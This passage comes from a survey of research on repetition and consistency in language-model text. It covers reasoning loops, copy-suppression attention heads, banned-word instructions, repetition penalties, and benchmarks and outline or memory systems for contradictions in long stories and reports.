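They also varied the temperature, a number that divides the output scores before the softmax step. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most probable token, and higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more common. All the reasoning models looped at low temperatures. These are some of the rates at zero:

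| Model | Answers with a loop |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen, 32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B | 30% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |

OpenThinker3 was trained on reasoning written by QwQ-32B but loops more often. Pipis and colleagues attribute this to errors in learning, since a model that had learned QwQ-32B's behaviour perfectly would loop just as rarely. The small OpenThinker3 model also looped more on harder problems, in 51% of attempts at the hardest and 13% at the easiest.

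To show how such errors cause loops, they used graphs like Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-star graphs, in which several paths lead from one node. In the training examples, the next step went towards the goal 70% of the time and back to the start 30% of the time. With five paths, a model that cannot tell which is right splits the 70% evenly and gives each 14%. Going back to the start is easy to learn and keeps its 30%, so it becomes the most probable step. At a temperature of zero, the model therefore keeps going back, although most of its training examples went forward.

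Pipis and colleagues saw something similar on a real problem about arranging 12 letters into six two-letter words. OpenThinker3 repeatedly worked out that each word is a pair of letters in alphabetical order, then got stuck repeating a single statement. When QwQ-32B took over just before that last loop, it made progress. In another problem, OpenThinker3 made a mistake about divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction and started again, but these restarts didn't help when it repeated the same mistake, which it did several times.

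A higher temperature makes a model more likely to try something different, and it removed most of the loops. But the small OpenThinker3 models still wrote much longer answers than their teacher, so Pipis and colleagues call raising the temperature a stopgap.

Closed models also repeat themselves. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes loops of numbers from loops of statements. Number loops were equally common in reasoning and ordinary models, but statement loops were much more common in reasoning models. Loops usually followed a change in the model's hidden states and a burst of sentences in which it reconsidered its work. The researchers could use the change in hidden states to predict statement loops before they formed.

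### Copy suppression

Copying is often a bad prediction, and some attention heads counteract it. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one such head in GPT-2 Small. They explain it with the phrase "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier layers predict that the next word is "love", which is already in the text.
2. The head, in one of the last layers, detects this prediction and attends back to "love".
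3. It lowers the score for "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

To test the explanation, they removed everything the head does except this mechanism. The mechanism alone accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text. In one real example, the text read "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe" and the next word was "passwords". The head lowered the probability of a third "Adobe" at that point.

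The head makes the model more accurate overall because the earlier layers put too much probability on copying. It lowers that probability but doesn't rule out a copy, so names can still recur. For the same reason, it cannot reliably prevent the loops that GPT-2 models were known for.

Copy suppression complicates experiments that disable parts of a model. In a task where GPT-2 Small must choose the right name to end a sentence, McDougall and colleagues disabled the three heads that copy the name. The suppressing heads then had less to suppress, which made up for some of the loss. Two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of this compensation. A small change in the output therefore doesn't prove that the disabled part was unimportant, including when researchers intervene on a model to look for planning.

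Evidence from newer models is less complete. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found 14 suppressing heads in one 160-million-parameter model and 15 in another. Both models are only slightly larger than GPT-2 Small. During training, copying heads were doing harm by step 1,800, but the suppressing heads did not reliably help until step 6,000.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) told a model with more than 1,000 attention heads not to mention a word, then disabled the heads one at a time. About 30% of the heads had been lowering the word's probability, and 27% had been raising it. Because the prompt told the model to avoid the word, the experiment does not show that the heads lowering its probability also suppress copying in ordinary text.

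### Duplicates in lists and restated points

To avoid duplicates in a list, a model has to compare each new item with all the earlier ones. Copy suppression could help when the new item begins with the same token as an old one. It would be less useful if the list already contained "New York City" and the model were about to write "NYC".

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, on short texts with 1 to 12 instructions each. A program checked every rule, including three against repetition:

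| Rule | Obeyed when it was the only instruction | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|
| End every sentence with a different word | 99% | 59% |
| Never repeat a two-word sequence | 51% | 52% |
| Never repeat any word | 47% | 28% |

The models did best on the rule against ending neighbouring sentences in the same word, which departs least from normal writing because such sentences rarely share a last word. A ban on repeating any word is much harder to follow because it rules out a second "the". These texts were also short, so the results are weak evidence of how models would handle a list of 200 items.

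Researchers describe failures in long lists more often than they count them. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) argues that a model writing a list in one pass, without a fixed order to follow, cannot check whether the list is complete, so it leaves out some items and repeats others. Its method divides the task into a planned structure and makes several attempts at each part. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), which asked models for random values, limited lists to 35 values because models skipped some or stopped early on longer lists. The smallest model shown, Llama-3.2-1B, did worse with lists than with single values, probably because it repeated itself.

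Restating a point in new words is harder to detect than an exact repeat, and most of the evidence about it is indirect. OpenThinker3 kept re-deriving the same fact before its exact loop began, and the neuron edits turned many exact loops into repeated self-correction in different words. Both suggest that a model can return to the same idea without copying a sentence. Methods that target repeated tokens would miss much of this repetition, and would also miss a scene that a novel repeats in different words.

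### Telling a model what to leave out

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this habit to incentives in training. According to Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'*, the instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, forbade the model to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons. These instructions put the word "goblins" in the model's context at the start of every session, and its attention heads can copy it from there.

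People who are told not to think of a white bear have trouble avoiding the thought. Mann and colleagues looked for a similar effect in nine open models. Their prompts introduced a topic, told the model not to mention something, such as the Eiffel Tower, and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of filler. In most of the models, the forbidden word was more probable soon after the instruction than after the longest filler. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, showed little or no effect.

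But any recently mentioned word may be more probable, whether or not the prompt forbids it. A better control would be a prompt that mentions the Eiffel Tower without an instruction. Several of the nine models also had not been trained to follow instructions. And the experiment measured probabilities at only one point in the text, so it doesn't show how often a model would write the word.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, did measure what a model wrote, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each of 2,500 prompts asked for a one-word answer, such as the missing word in "Spill the ___", and forbade the expected one, "beans". Rana first measured the probability P₀ that the model would give this answer without the ban, then sampled 16 answers with it. The fitted chance of breaking the rule was

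P(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

The measured rate was 5% when P₀ was below 0.2 and 44% when it was 0.8 or more. The test is deliberately hard because the model must answer in one word, so it cannot paraphrase to avoid the banned word.

Rana compared the banned word's probability with and without the ban to see how often naming the word makes it more probable. The model's most probable answer broke the ban on 624 prompts. In 27% of these, the ban had raised the word's probability. In another 40%, it had lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to prevent the word. In the remaining third, it had made little difference. The ban also raised the word's probability in 13% of the cases where the model complied with the ban. Naming a word can therefore cause the model to use it, but most failures happened because the ban was too weak.

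Failures and successes diverged in the last six layers, where the feedforward networks pushed towards the expected answer and attention pushed weakly against it. In failures, the feedforward push was stronger and the attention push weaker. Where the model attended did not explain the difference, since it attended more to the banned word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

Rana then replaced the late hidden states at the answer position with those from a run without the ban. This raised the banned word's probability by up to 0.38 on average when the model had obeyed the ban, but lowered it by up to 0.15 when the model had failed. In the failures, therefore, the ban had changed those hidden states in a way that made the word more likely.

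A longer answer gives a model more ways to avoid a forbidden word. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models play Taboo in Italian, a game in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. They used 194 cards from the board game and also counted words with the same root as a forbidden word as violations. Gemma 3 4B produced a valid description for 34% of the cards without being told the forbidden words, and for 91% when the prompt listed them. So naming the words prevented far more violations than it caused.

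Candussio and colleagues also tried steering Gemma's hidden states away from the forbidden words without naming them, but only about 56% of the descriptions were valid. Blocking the words directly as the model wrote raised the figure to between 96% and 98.5%. In most of the remaining failures, the model used the word it was supposed to describe.

Vasileva's results are the most useful for recent models. When the only instruction was to avoid a certain word, the models obeyed 98% of the time. With eight or more instructions, this fell to 87%. The tests compare as follows:

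| Task | Model | Answers that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One-word answer, banned word unlikely | Qwen2.5-7B | 5% |
| One-word answer, banned word expected | Qwen2.5-7B | 44% |
| Taboo | Gemma 3 4B | 9% |
| Taboo, without reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B | 28% |
| Taboo, with reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B | 3% |
| Short text, one instruction | Average of 15 models | 2% |
| Short text, eight or more instructions | Average of 15 models | 13% |

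The 13% may be slightly too high. Some models did not mark where their answer began, so the program also checked their reasoning, which could name the banned word. On the other hand, some banned words might not have appeared even without the instruction.

Avoiding a letter was much harder than avoiding a word. Models succeeded 47% of the time when avoiding a letter was the only instruction. Llama 3.1 405B failed 511 times across all the tests, while GPT-5.5 failed 58 times, and 50 of those 58 failures were refusals whose explanation contained the letter. Other models broke the rule by restating it, as in "Constraint L1 requires no letter 'k'". When models broke the rule in the text itself, 71% of the violations came in the first fifth of the answer, so the models did not usually follow the rule at first and forget it later.

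Vasileva also had three models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, plan before they wrote. Planning did not consistently let them follow more instructions at once than a prompt of the same length that didn't ask for a plan. An outline can settle the order of the sentences, but the model must still avoid the forbidden letter in every word.

Rana suggests leaving the forbidden word out of the instruction, such as writing "do not mention any cities" instead of "do not say Paris", but did not test this. The Taboo results are a reason for caution, since vaguer instructions might do more harm than good.

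### Repetition penalties

A program can also discourage repetition by changing the model's output scores. The standard repetition penalty, which *MAGA-Bench* (2026) credits to Keskar and colleagues' work from 2019, applies to every token that the model has already written. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule for a token with score z as

- z′ = z / θ if z is positive
- z′ = z × θ if z is negative

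where θ is typically between 1.1 and 1.3. Both operations make the token less likely. The separate rule for negative scores is necessary because dividing −4 by 1.25 gives −3.2, which would make the token more likely.

Two other penalties subtract a fixed amount:

z′ = z − α × (number of times the token has appeared) − β × (1 if it has appeared, otherwise 0)

The α term is the frequency penalty, which grows with every use, and the β term is the presence penalty, which doesn't.

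None of these formulas takes the meaning of the text into account. Suppose the biography of Mara Keller reaches "The university gave the chair of chemistry to Dr". The model gives "Keller" a score of 8 and "Weber", a name not yet in the text, a score of 6. If these are the only candidates, the penalties have the following effect (the scores are invented):

| Setting | Probability of "Keller" | Probability of "Weber" |
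|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 88% | 12% |
| Repetition penalty, θ = 1.1 | 78% | 22% |
| Repetition penalty, θ = 1.3 | 54% | 46% |
| Frequency penalty, α = 0.1, after 30 uses of "Keller" | 27% | 73% |

The frequency penalty affects the main character's name most because it appears most often. If the program then samples "Weber" instead, later sentences may describe Weber as a rival who won the post. The penalty can also affect technical terms. If a report defines "salinity" and the penalty leads the model to write "saltiness" or "salt content", a reader may wonder whether these are different measurements.

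The size of the repetition penalty's effect is also partly arbitrary. Without a penalty, adding 10 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged. But adding 10 in the example would raise the scores to 18 and 16, which a penalty of θ = 1.3 would change to 13.8 and 16. The probability of "Keller" would then fall to about 10% instead of 54%.

In very long texts, a penalty on everything written so far eventually covers nearly all common words. *TokenSwift* (2025) therefore penalises only the most recent tokens. This lifts the penalty from a name that last appeared several pages ago, but a main character's name that appears in every paragraph would still be penalised.

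Xu and colleagues tried to avoid repetition by fine-tuning their model on sentences repeated many times, mixed with ordinary text. For the repeated sentences, the loss is lowest when each token's probability is λ times its probability in the previous copy. With λ = 0.5, the target probability halves at every repeat. Training on the ordinary text still rewards copying names and set phrases where they belong. The fine-tuned model repeated itself less and was no worse at predicting text.

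## Consistency across long stories and reports

Language models can now write stories of 100,000 words, but these stories still contain contradictions, mostly in details and timelines. Models contradict themselves less when they write from an outline and keep a good record of what has happened so far in the story. Much of this improvement comes from better access to earlier facts, so it is weak evidence about how well models plan without writing the plan down.

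### Four properties of a long text

A text can be free of contradictions and still fail as a story. Here is a short example about Mara Keller, the invented chemist:

> On Monday, Mara Keller measured the salt level in the estuary and wrote it in her notebook. A brass key lay on her desk. On Tuesday, she measured the salt level again and wrote it down. On Wednesday, she took another measurement and recorded it in her notebook.

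A story can be free of contradictions and still have a plot that doesn't develop, a key that never matters, and a scene that occurs three times. Most benchmarks test for only one or two of these problems, so a good score on contradictions is no evidence that a story develops.

The properties also differ in what they can reveal about planning. A model can avoid contradicting or repeating itself just by attending to what it has already written, whereas building towards an ending depends on text still to come. Early details that matter later are harder to interpret. The same story could result whether the model mentions a key early on because it will open a safe in chapter nine, or writes about a locked safe in chapter nine and uses the key because one is already in the text.

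### Contradictions in stories of about 10,000 words

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts give only a basic situation. Others provide an opening to continue, a plot summary to expand, or a beginning and ending to connect. A judge model, OpenAI's o4-mini, checked the stories for 19 types of error and had to quote both conflicting passages. In one story, a character's blue eyes later became emerald.

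They report consistency error density, the number of errors per 10,000 words:

| Model | Average length in words | Errors per 10,000 words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,237 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.71 | 0.09 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. Most models made more errors when the prompt gave only a basic situation, probably because they had to invent more of the facts.

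The most common errors were in factual details (such as names, numbers and appearances) and in the timeline and plot. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) found the same with newer models. When GPT-5.6 Luna wrote 10,000-word stories in one go, these two groups made up 71% of its errors. Mismatched numbers were the most common single type, and changes of style or perspective were very rare.

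Li, Guo and colleagues also recorded where seven types of error occurred. For six of them, the original fact came on average 20% to 24% of the way through the story, and the contradiction came 34% to 49% through. Contradictions about geography spanned the greatest distance, 31% of the story, or about 2,500 words in an 8,000-word story. Unexplained switches of perspective, such as from "I" to "she", spanned only 5%.

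They conclude that contradictions cluster between 40% and 60% of the way through a text, but only two of the seven averages fall in that range. If the two conflicting passages were placed at random, the earlier one would come a third of the way through on average and the later one two thirds. The contradictions they found came well before the two-thirds point. Models may contradict facts soon after introducing them, or the judge may miss more errors towards the end.

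In two Qwen3 models, average uncertainty about the next token was 12% and 19% higher in passages with errors than in the text as a whole. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest using high uncertainty as a warning sign. But many of the errors involve names and numbers, which are often hard to predict even when they are right, so a fairer comparison would be with correct names and numbers.

### How reliable the judges are

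To test their judge, Li, Guo and colleagues had another model plant 1,000 errors in 200 stories. The judge found 55% of them, and 88% of the errors it reported were real. It found 63% of the errors in factual details but only 35% of those in style and perspective. Two professional web novelists found 14% on average. However, they finished all 200 stories in two days and earned $1 per story, so their results are a poor guide to what a careful reader would notice.

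Judges also miss more errors as stories get longer. When Wan and Chen had a judge read whole stories by an early version of their system, it reported 3.7 contradictions in stories of 20,000 words and 9.3 in stories of 100,000, so the number of contradictions per word appeared to halve. They therefore gave the judge the full story but had it report only contradictions that appeared in roughly the last 10,000 words.

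They tested this method by planting 120 pairs of conflicting statements, some about 100,000 words apart. Their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, detected every pair, whereas a weaker judge's detection rate had fallen from 93% in shorter stories to 53% in longer ones. The planted statements were conspicuous, so the judge may still miss subtle contradictions. It also reported a contradiction of the type under test in 6 of 24 consistent pairs, and it listed each planted contradiction under about four types on average.

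The choice of judge can change the results more than the choice of writing model. In two studies, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote stories of about 10,000 to 12,000 words from the same kind of open prompt, and both studies counted errors per 10,000 words. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used o4-mini as the judge and reported 1.3, though from only five stories. Wan and Chen used DeepSeek-V4-Pro and reported 6.2 by the benchmark's standard count. These scores can rank methods within a study, but they are not reliable counts of the errors a reader would find.

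Other benchmarks point to the same weakness. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) inserted plot holes into human-written stories and asked models to find them. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) notes that the models did much worse on longer stories, however much they reasoned. Ahuja and colleagues also had models generate stories, and detected plot holes in them more than twice as often as in the human originals. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that models trained to score answers did much worse on long texts, and that an error's position affected each model differently.

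Judges of overall writing quality are also imperfect. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) reports that the judge for WritingBench, a widely used writing test, agrees with people 83% of the time. That figure is for a small model trained on human ratings. Wan and Chen used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge on the same test, so the figure does not apply to their results.

### Keeping to instructions over a long answer

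A long text can also drift away from what the user asked for. The LongGenBench benchmark ties requirements to particular places in a long answer, so that a program can check each one where it is due. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reviews this and related tests and concludes that models follow instructions less well as the answer gets longer and as the number of instructions grows, and that an instruction's position also matters. It notes that the instructions within one answer tend to succeed or fail together, so treating them as independent can make the margin of error look up to three times too small.

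Another benchmark, *LongGenBench* (2024), asked models to solve many school maths problems in one long response. Models did worse than usual. The long prompt might have been the cause, but when the researchers kept it and asked for a short answer, the results indicated that writing the long response was the main difficulty. The models tested are now old, and their responses were short by current standards.

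Models often fail to follow length instructions. In Wan and Chen's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna came within 20% of a requested 10,000 words on 74% of first attempts, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on only 21%. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) tests requests for much longer texts, with 5 to 500 chapters and a minimum word count for each chapter.

Some benchmarks penalise short answers more than long ones. *LARFT* (2026) describes a rule under which an answer half the requested length scores 50 out of 100 and one twice the requested length scores 67. This matters when comparing how many contradictions models produce, because a model can avoid many of them by stopping early.

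### Plots that develop

Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, measure development by how hard a story's ending is to predict. They stop after each sentence, starting a tenth of the way through, and have Qwen3-32B write 100 possible endings. A second model counts how many fail to match what really happens. The "late" column below covers the last fifth of each story, and EQ-Bench is a popular test in which a model scores creative writing:

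| Stories | Wrong endings, whole story | Wrong endings, late | EQ-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 77% | 61% | 78.6 |
| Amateur, selected | 69% | 31% | 60.9 |
| Amateur, unselected | 66% | 38% | 45.8 |
| Ten top language models | 63% | 22% | 82.0 to 83.8 for three of them |

The model-written stories had the highest quality scores and the most predictable endings. They also resolved uncertainty faster. After uncertainty about the ending peaked, 52% of the peak remained over the next ten positions in the *New Yorker* stories, compared with 23% in the models' stories.

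An unpredictable ending isn't always good, since a random one would score very well. Qwen3-32B may also be better at predicting stories by other language models than stories by people. Sui and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between their measure and expert ratings of tension, but with only six stories this could easily be due to chance.

A report has an argument where a story has a plot. *ReportLogic* (2026) describes an answer to a career question. The answer lists the risks of a choice, then moves abruptly to its long-term benefits, joining the two with a phrase like "therefore, in the long run" but never weighing the benefits against the risks. A judge that counts contradictions would find nothing wrong. *TVIR* (2026), for instance, instructs its judge to consider only statements that conflict within the report, and to ignore factual accuracy and changes of terminology that cause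 no conflict.

### Details that pay off, and scenes that repeat

In *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, someone steals a boot from Sir Henry's hotel room, and much later the reader learns that it gave the hound his scent. Yun, Zhou and colleagues collected similar pairs of setup and payoff from book summaries for *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation* (2026). They cut off each summary just before the payoff and asked models for the next sentence. A judge gave 1 point if the sentence implied the real payoff, 0.5 if it was unrelated and 0 if it contradicted it. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.57, slightly above the score for an unrelated sentence.

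Yun and colleagues then tried a system that lists each open setup, the event that should trigger its payoff, and the payoff itself. GPT-4.1-mini's score rose to 0.91, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.66 to 0.94. But the system puts the expected payoff into the prompt, so the models may have improved mainly because they no longer had to work out what should happen.

In a harder test, models received each story gradually and had to identify when a setup paid off. GPT-4.1-mini was right 58% of the time with a prompt about the setups and 70% with the full system. With the prompt alone, it identified the payoff too early 235 times and too late 17 times. These early calls resemble the fast resolutions in Sui and colleagues' results, although this test used human-written stories.

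Repetition can occur within one text or across many. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation* (2026), DeepSeek continued the same opening five times, and all five stories went from amnesia to new information, a growing conflict, a new power or mark, and a battle. *Style over Story* (2025) cites work in which the same plot elements recurred across different models. If a model produces the same plot every time, the ending is predictable, but that doesn't mean the model represented the ending in advance.

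Repeated scenes differ from exact loops because the wording changes. For reports, *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) has a judge compare every pair of paragraphs and score each pair from 0 to 4, where 4 means no overlap, then averages the scores. In a long report, this average can stay high despite obvious repetition. A 50-paragraph report has 1,225 pairs, so if five are complete repeats and the rest don't overlap, it still scores 3.98. Counting the repeated pairs would be more informative.

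### Writing the plan down

Researchers have tried to improve long texts by having models write outlines first. *Planning Beyond Text* (2026) traces this approach to systems such as Re3 (2022), which repeatedly prompted the model with the relevant context, and DOC (2023), which used a more detailed outline. In these systems, a logical error in an early step often led to more errors later. An outline also doesn't contain the details that a model invents while writing, such as a character's birth date.

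Newer systems therefore update a record of the story after each chapter or scene. Wan and Chen's system, NSTAgent, works as follows:

1. The model writes a premise of about 300 words and an outline with a title, description and target length for each chapter. For longer stories, it first writes a synopsis and divides the story into acts. The outline then stays fixed.
2. Before each chapter, the model receives the user's request, the full outline and the current record. It doesn't automatically see the earlier chapters, but it can search or reread them.
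3. It writes the chapter. A program rejects the chapter if its length is more than 20% off target.
4. The model can correct factual errors in this chapter or earlier ones.
5. It updates the record, which has three parts: the current situation of each character, past events that the outline doesn't mention, and promises to the reader that the story has yet to keep.

Wan and Chen compared this with other methods on stories of 10,000 words. The table shows contradictions per 10,000 words. Unlike the benchmark's standard count, it includes every contradiction the judge reported, even several of the same type:

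| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Whole story in one go | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| StoryWriter (event plan and compressed history) | 11.8 | 7.7 |
| Outline and a summary rewritten after each chapter | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| NSTAgent | 6.4 | 6.8 |

NSTAgent reduced contradictions by 31% for DeepSeek and 14% for GPT-5.6 Luna compared with writing the story in one go. Writing quality rose slightly for DeepSeek, from 8.7 to 9.0 out of 10, and hardly changed for Luna. With DeepSeek, a story cost about 17 cents instead of 2.

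Plans and records don't always help. DOME, a 2025 system that uses an outline and a database of facts, had 16.8 contradictions per 10,000 words with DeepSeek and 11.4 with Luna, though on a smaller set of prompts. Li, Yang and colleagues also found that DOME sometimes did worse than having the model write the whole story in one go. They suggest a loosely controlled process can add noise when the model is already strong.

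ConWriter checks each scene of a story before accepting it. It lists what must be true before the scene, what must change during it and what must not happen. If the draft breaks one of these conditions, the model rewrites only the sentences at fault. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, errors per 10,000 words fell from 0.66 to 0.33, or from about 16 errors to 8 across 20 stories of 12,000 words each. ConWriter also halved the error rate for Qwen3.5-Plus, but the stories it produced with that model were about a third longer. Judges find fewer errors per word in longer texts, so part of that improvement may not be real.

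A record can also preserve a mistake. In one NSTAgent story, Bishop Armitage became Bishop Haldane in chapter four. The model entered the new name in the record, and later chapters used it. The model could have caught this by searching the first chapter, but Luna almost never searched. Both models rarely used the correction tool, with an average of 0.1 to 2.3 uses per story. Some stories also need separate records for what each character believes, as in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026). Otherwise a detective might act on a fact that only the narrator knows.

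Systems that write reports use similar steps. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) drafts up to three chapters at a time from an outline, checks for contradictions with finished chapters, and rereads the assembled report for consistency. But *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that research agents were unreliable when revising a report over several rounds.

### Whether an outline works as a plan or as memory

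If a model writes better with an outline, its unwritten planning may have been inadequate, or the outline may have served as a memory aid. The outline stays in the input, where the model can look up who the characters are and what should have happened by chapter six. This could help even if the model was already planning well.

One way to separate the two is to keep the outline the same and change only the memory. Wan and Chen did this by giving NSTAgent and the rolling-summary method identical outlines. These are the contradictions per 10,000 words near the end of each story (for the shortest stories, throughout):

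| Story length in words | DeepSeek, summary | DeepSeek, NSTAgent | Luna, summary | Luna, NSTAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

For Luna, NSTAgent's advantage appeared only in stories longer than 10,000 words. The outline was the same, so a better plan cannot explain these differences. In one of Luna's stories, chapter 13 gave Dr. Vale's birth year as 1961. The summary later listed it as "approximately 1963", and in chapter 38 she gave her birth date as 6 February 1963. The summary was thousands of words long by then, so the model probably lost the date through repeated rewriting rather than lack of space.

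Wan and Chen also removed parts of NSTAgent while keeping the outline. Removing either kind of memory increased contradictions in DeepSeek's 20,000-word stories, from 8.4 to 9.4 without the record and to 9.8 when the model could no longer search, reread or correct earlier chapters.

The list of unkept promises was less effective for Luna than for DeepSeek. In Luna's 100,000-word stories, abandoned plot elements were almost as common with NSTAgent (1.90) as with the summary (1.94). For DeepSeek, they fell from 1.18 with the summary to 0.85 with NSTAgent. Listing an open thread may not be enough if the fixed outline leaves no place to resolve it.

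None of these studies ran the opposite experiment, keeping the record and removing the outline. The closest comparison is writing a 10,000-word story in one go versus using an outline with a rolling summary. The outline and summary made almost no difference for DeepSeek (9.3 and 9.2) and seemed to help Luna (8.0 and 6.7). But a model writing in one go can attend to every earlier word, while the other method provides only a summary, so a helpful outline could have made up for the weaker memory.

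These comparisons have other problems as a test of unwritten planning. Both models used their default reasoning modes, so they may have written a private outline even when writing the story in one go. With DeepSeek, NSTAgent also generated about five times as many tokens per story, and the extra computation alone might have helped. With older models, *LongEval* (2025) found that writing from a plan gave much better overall scores than writing directly. But the texts GPT-4o wrote directly scored 82 out of 100 for following the required content and only 21 for length, so the plan may have helped largely by making the texts longer.

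Contradictions are also a poor measure of planning. A model can keep a character's eyes blue by retrieving a fact, without knowing how the story ends. Sui and colleagues' results on predictable endings are more relevant. When the researchers gave a model a detailed written plan of what each part of the story should do and hide from the reader, this closed about half of the gap with *The New Yorker* on their measure. A better memory for past events would not obviously have this effect. However, they took the structure of each plan from an existing story, so the improvement may come more from a borrowed plot than from planning ahead.

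A written plan may matter most when a story depends on a secret. If the outline names the murderer, a model can write clues that fit that character without revealing the name. Without an outline, the model may not settle on a murderer until it writes the name, as with the secret words in the guessing games. Pochinkov and colleagues tried to decode whole outlines from hidden states and recovered little beyond the subject, which is consistent with this possibility but doesn't establish it.

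Researchers could test this by having a model continue a mystery many times from several points, as in the fox example, and checking how late in the story the murderer's identity still varies between continuations.
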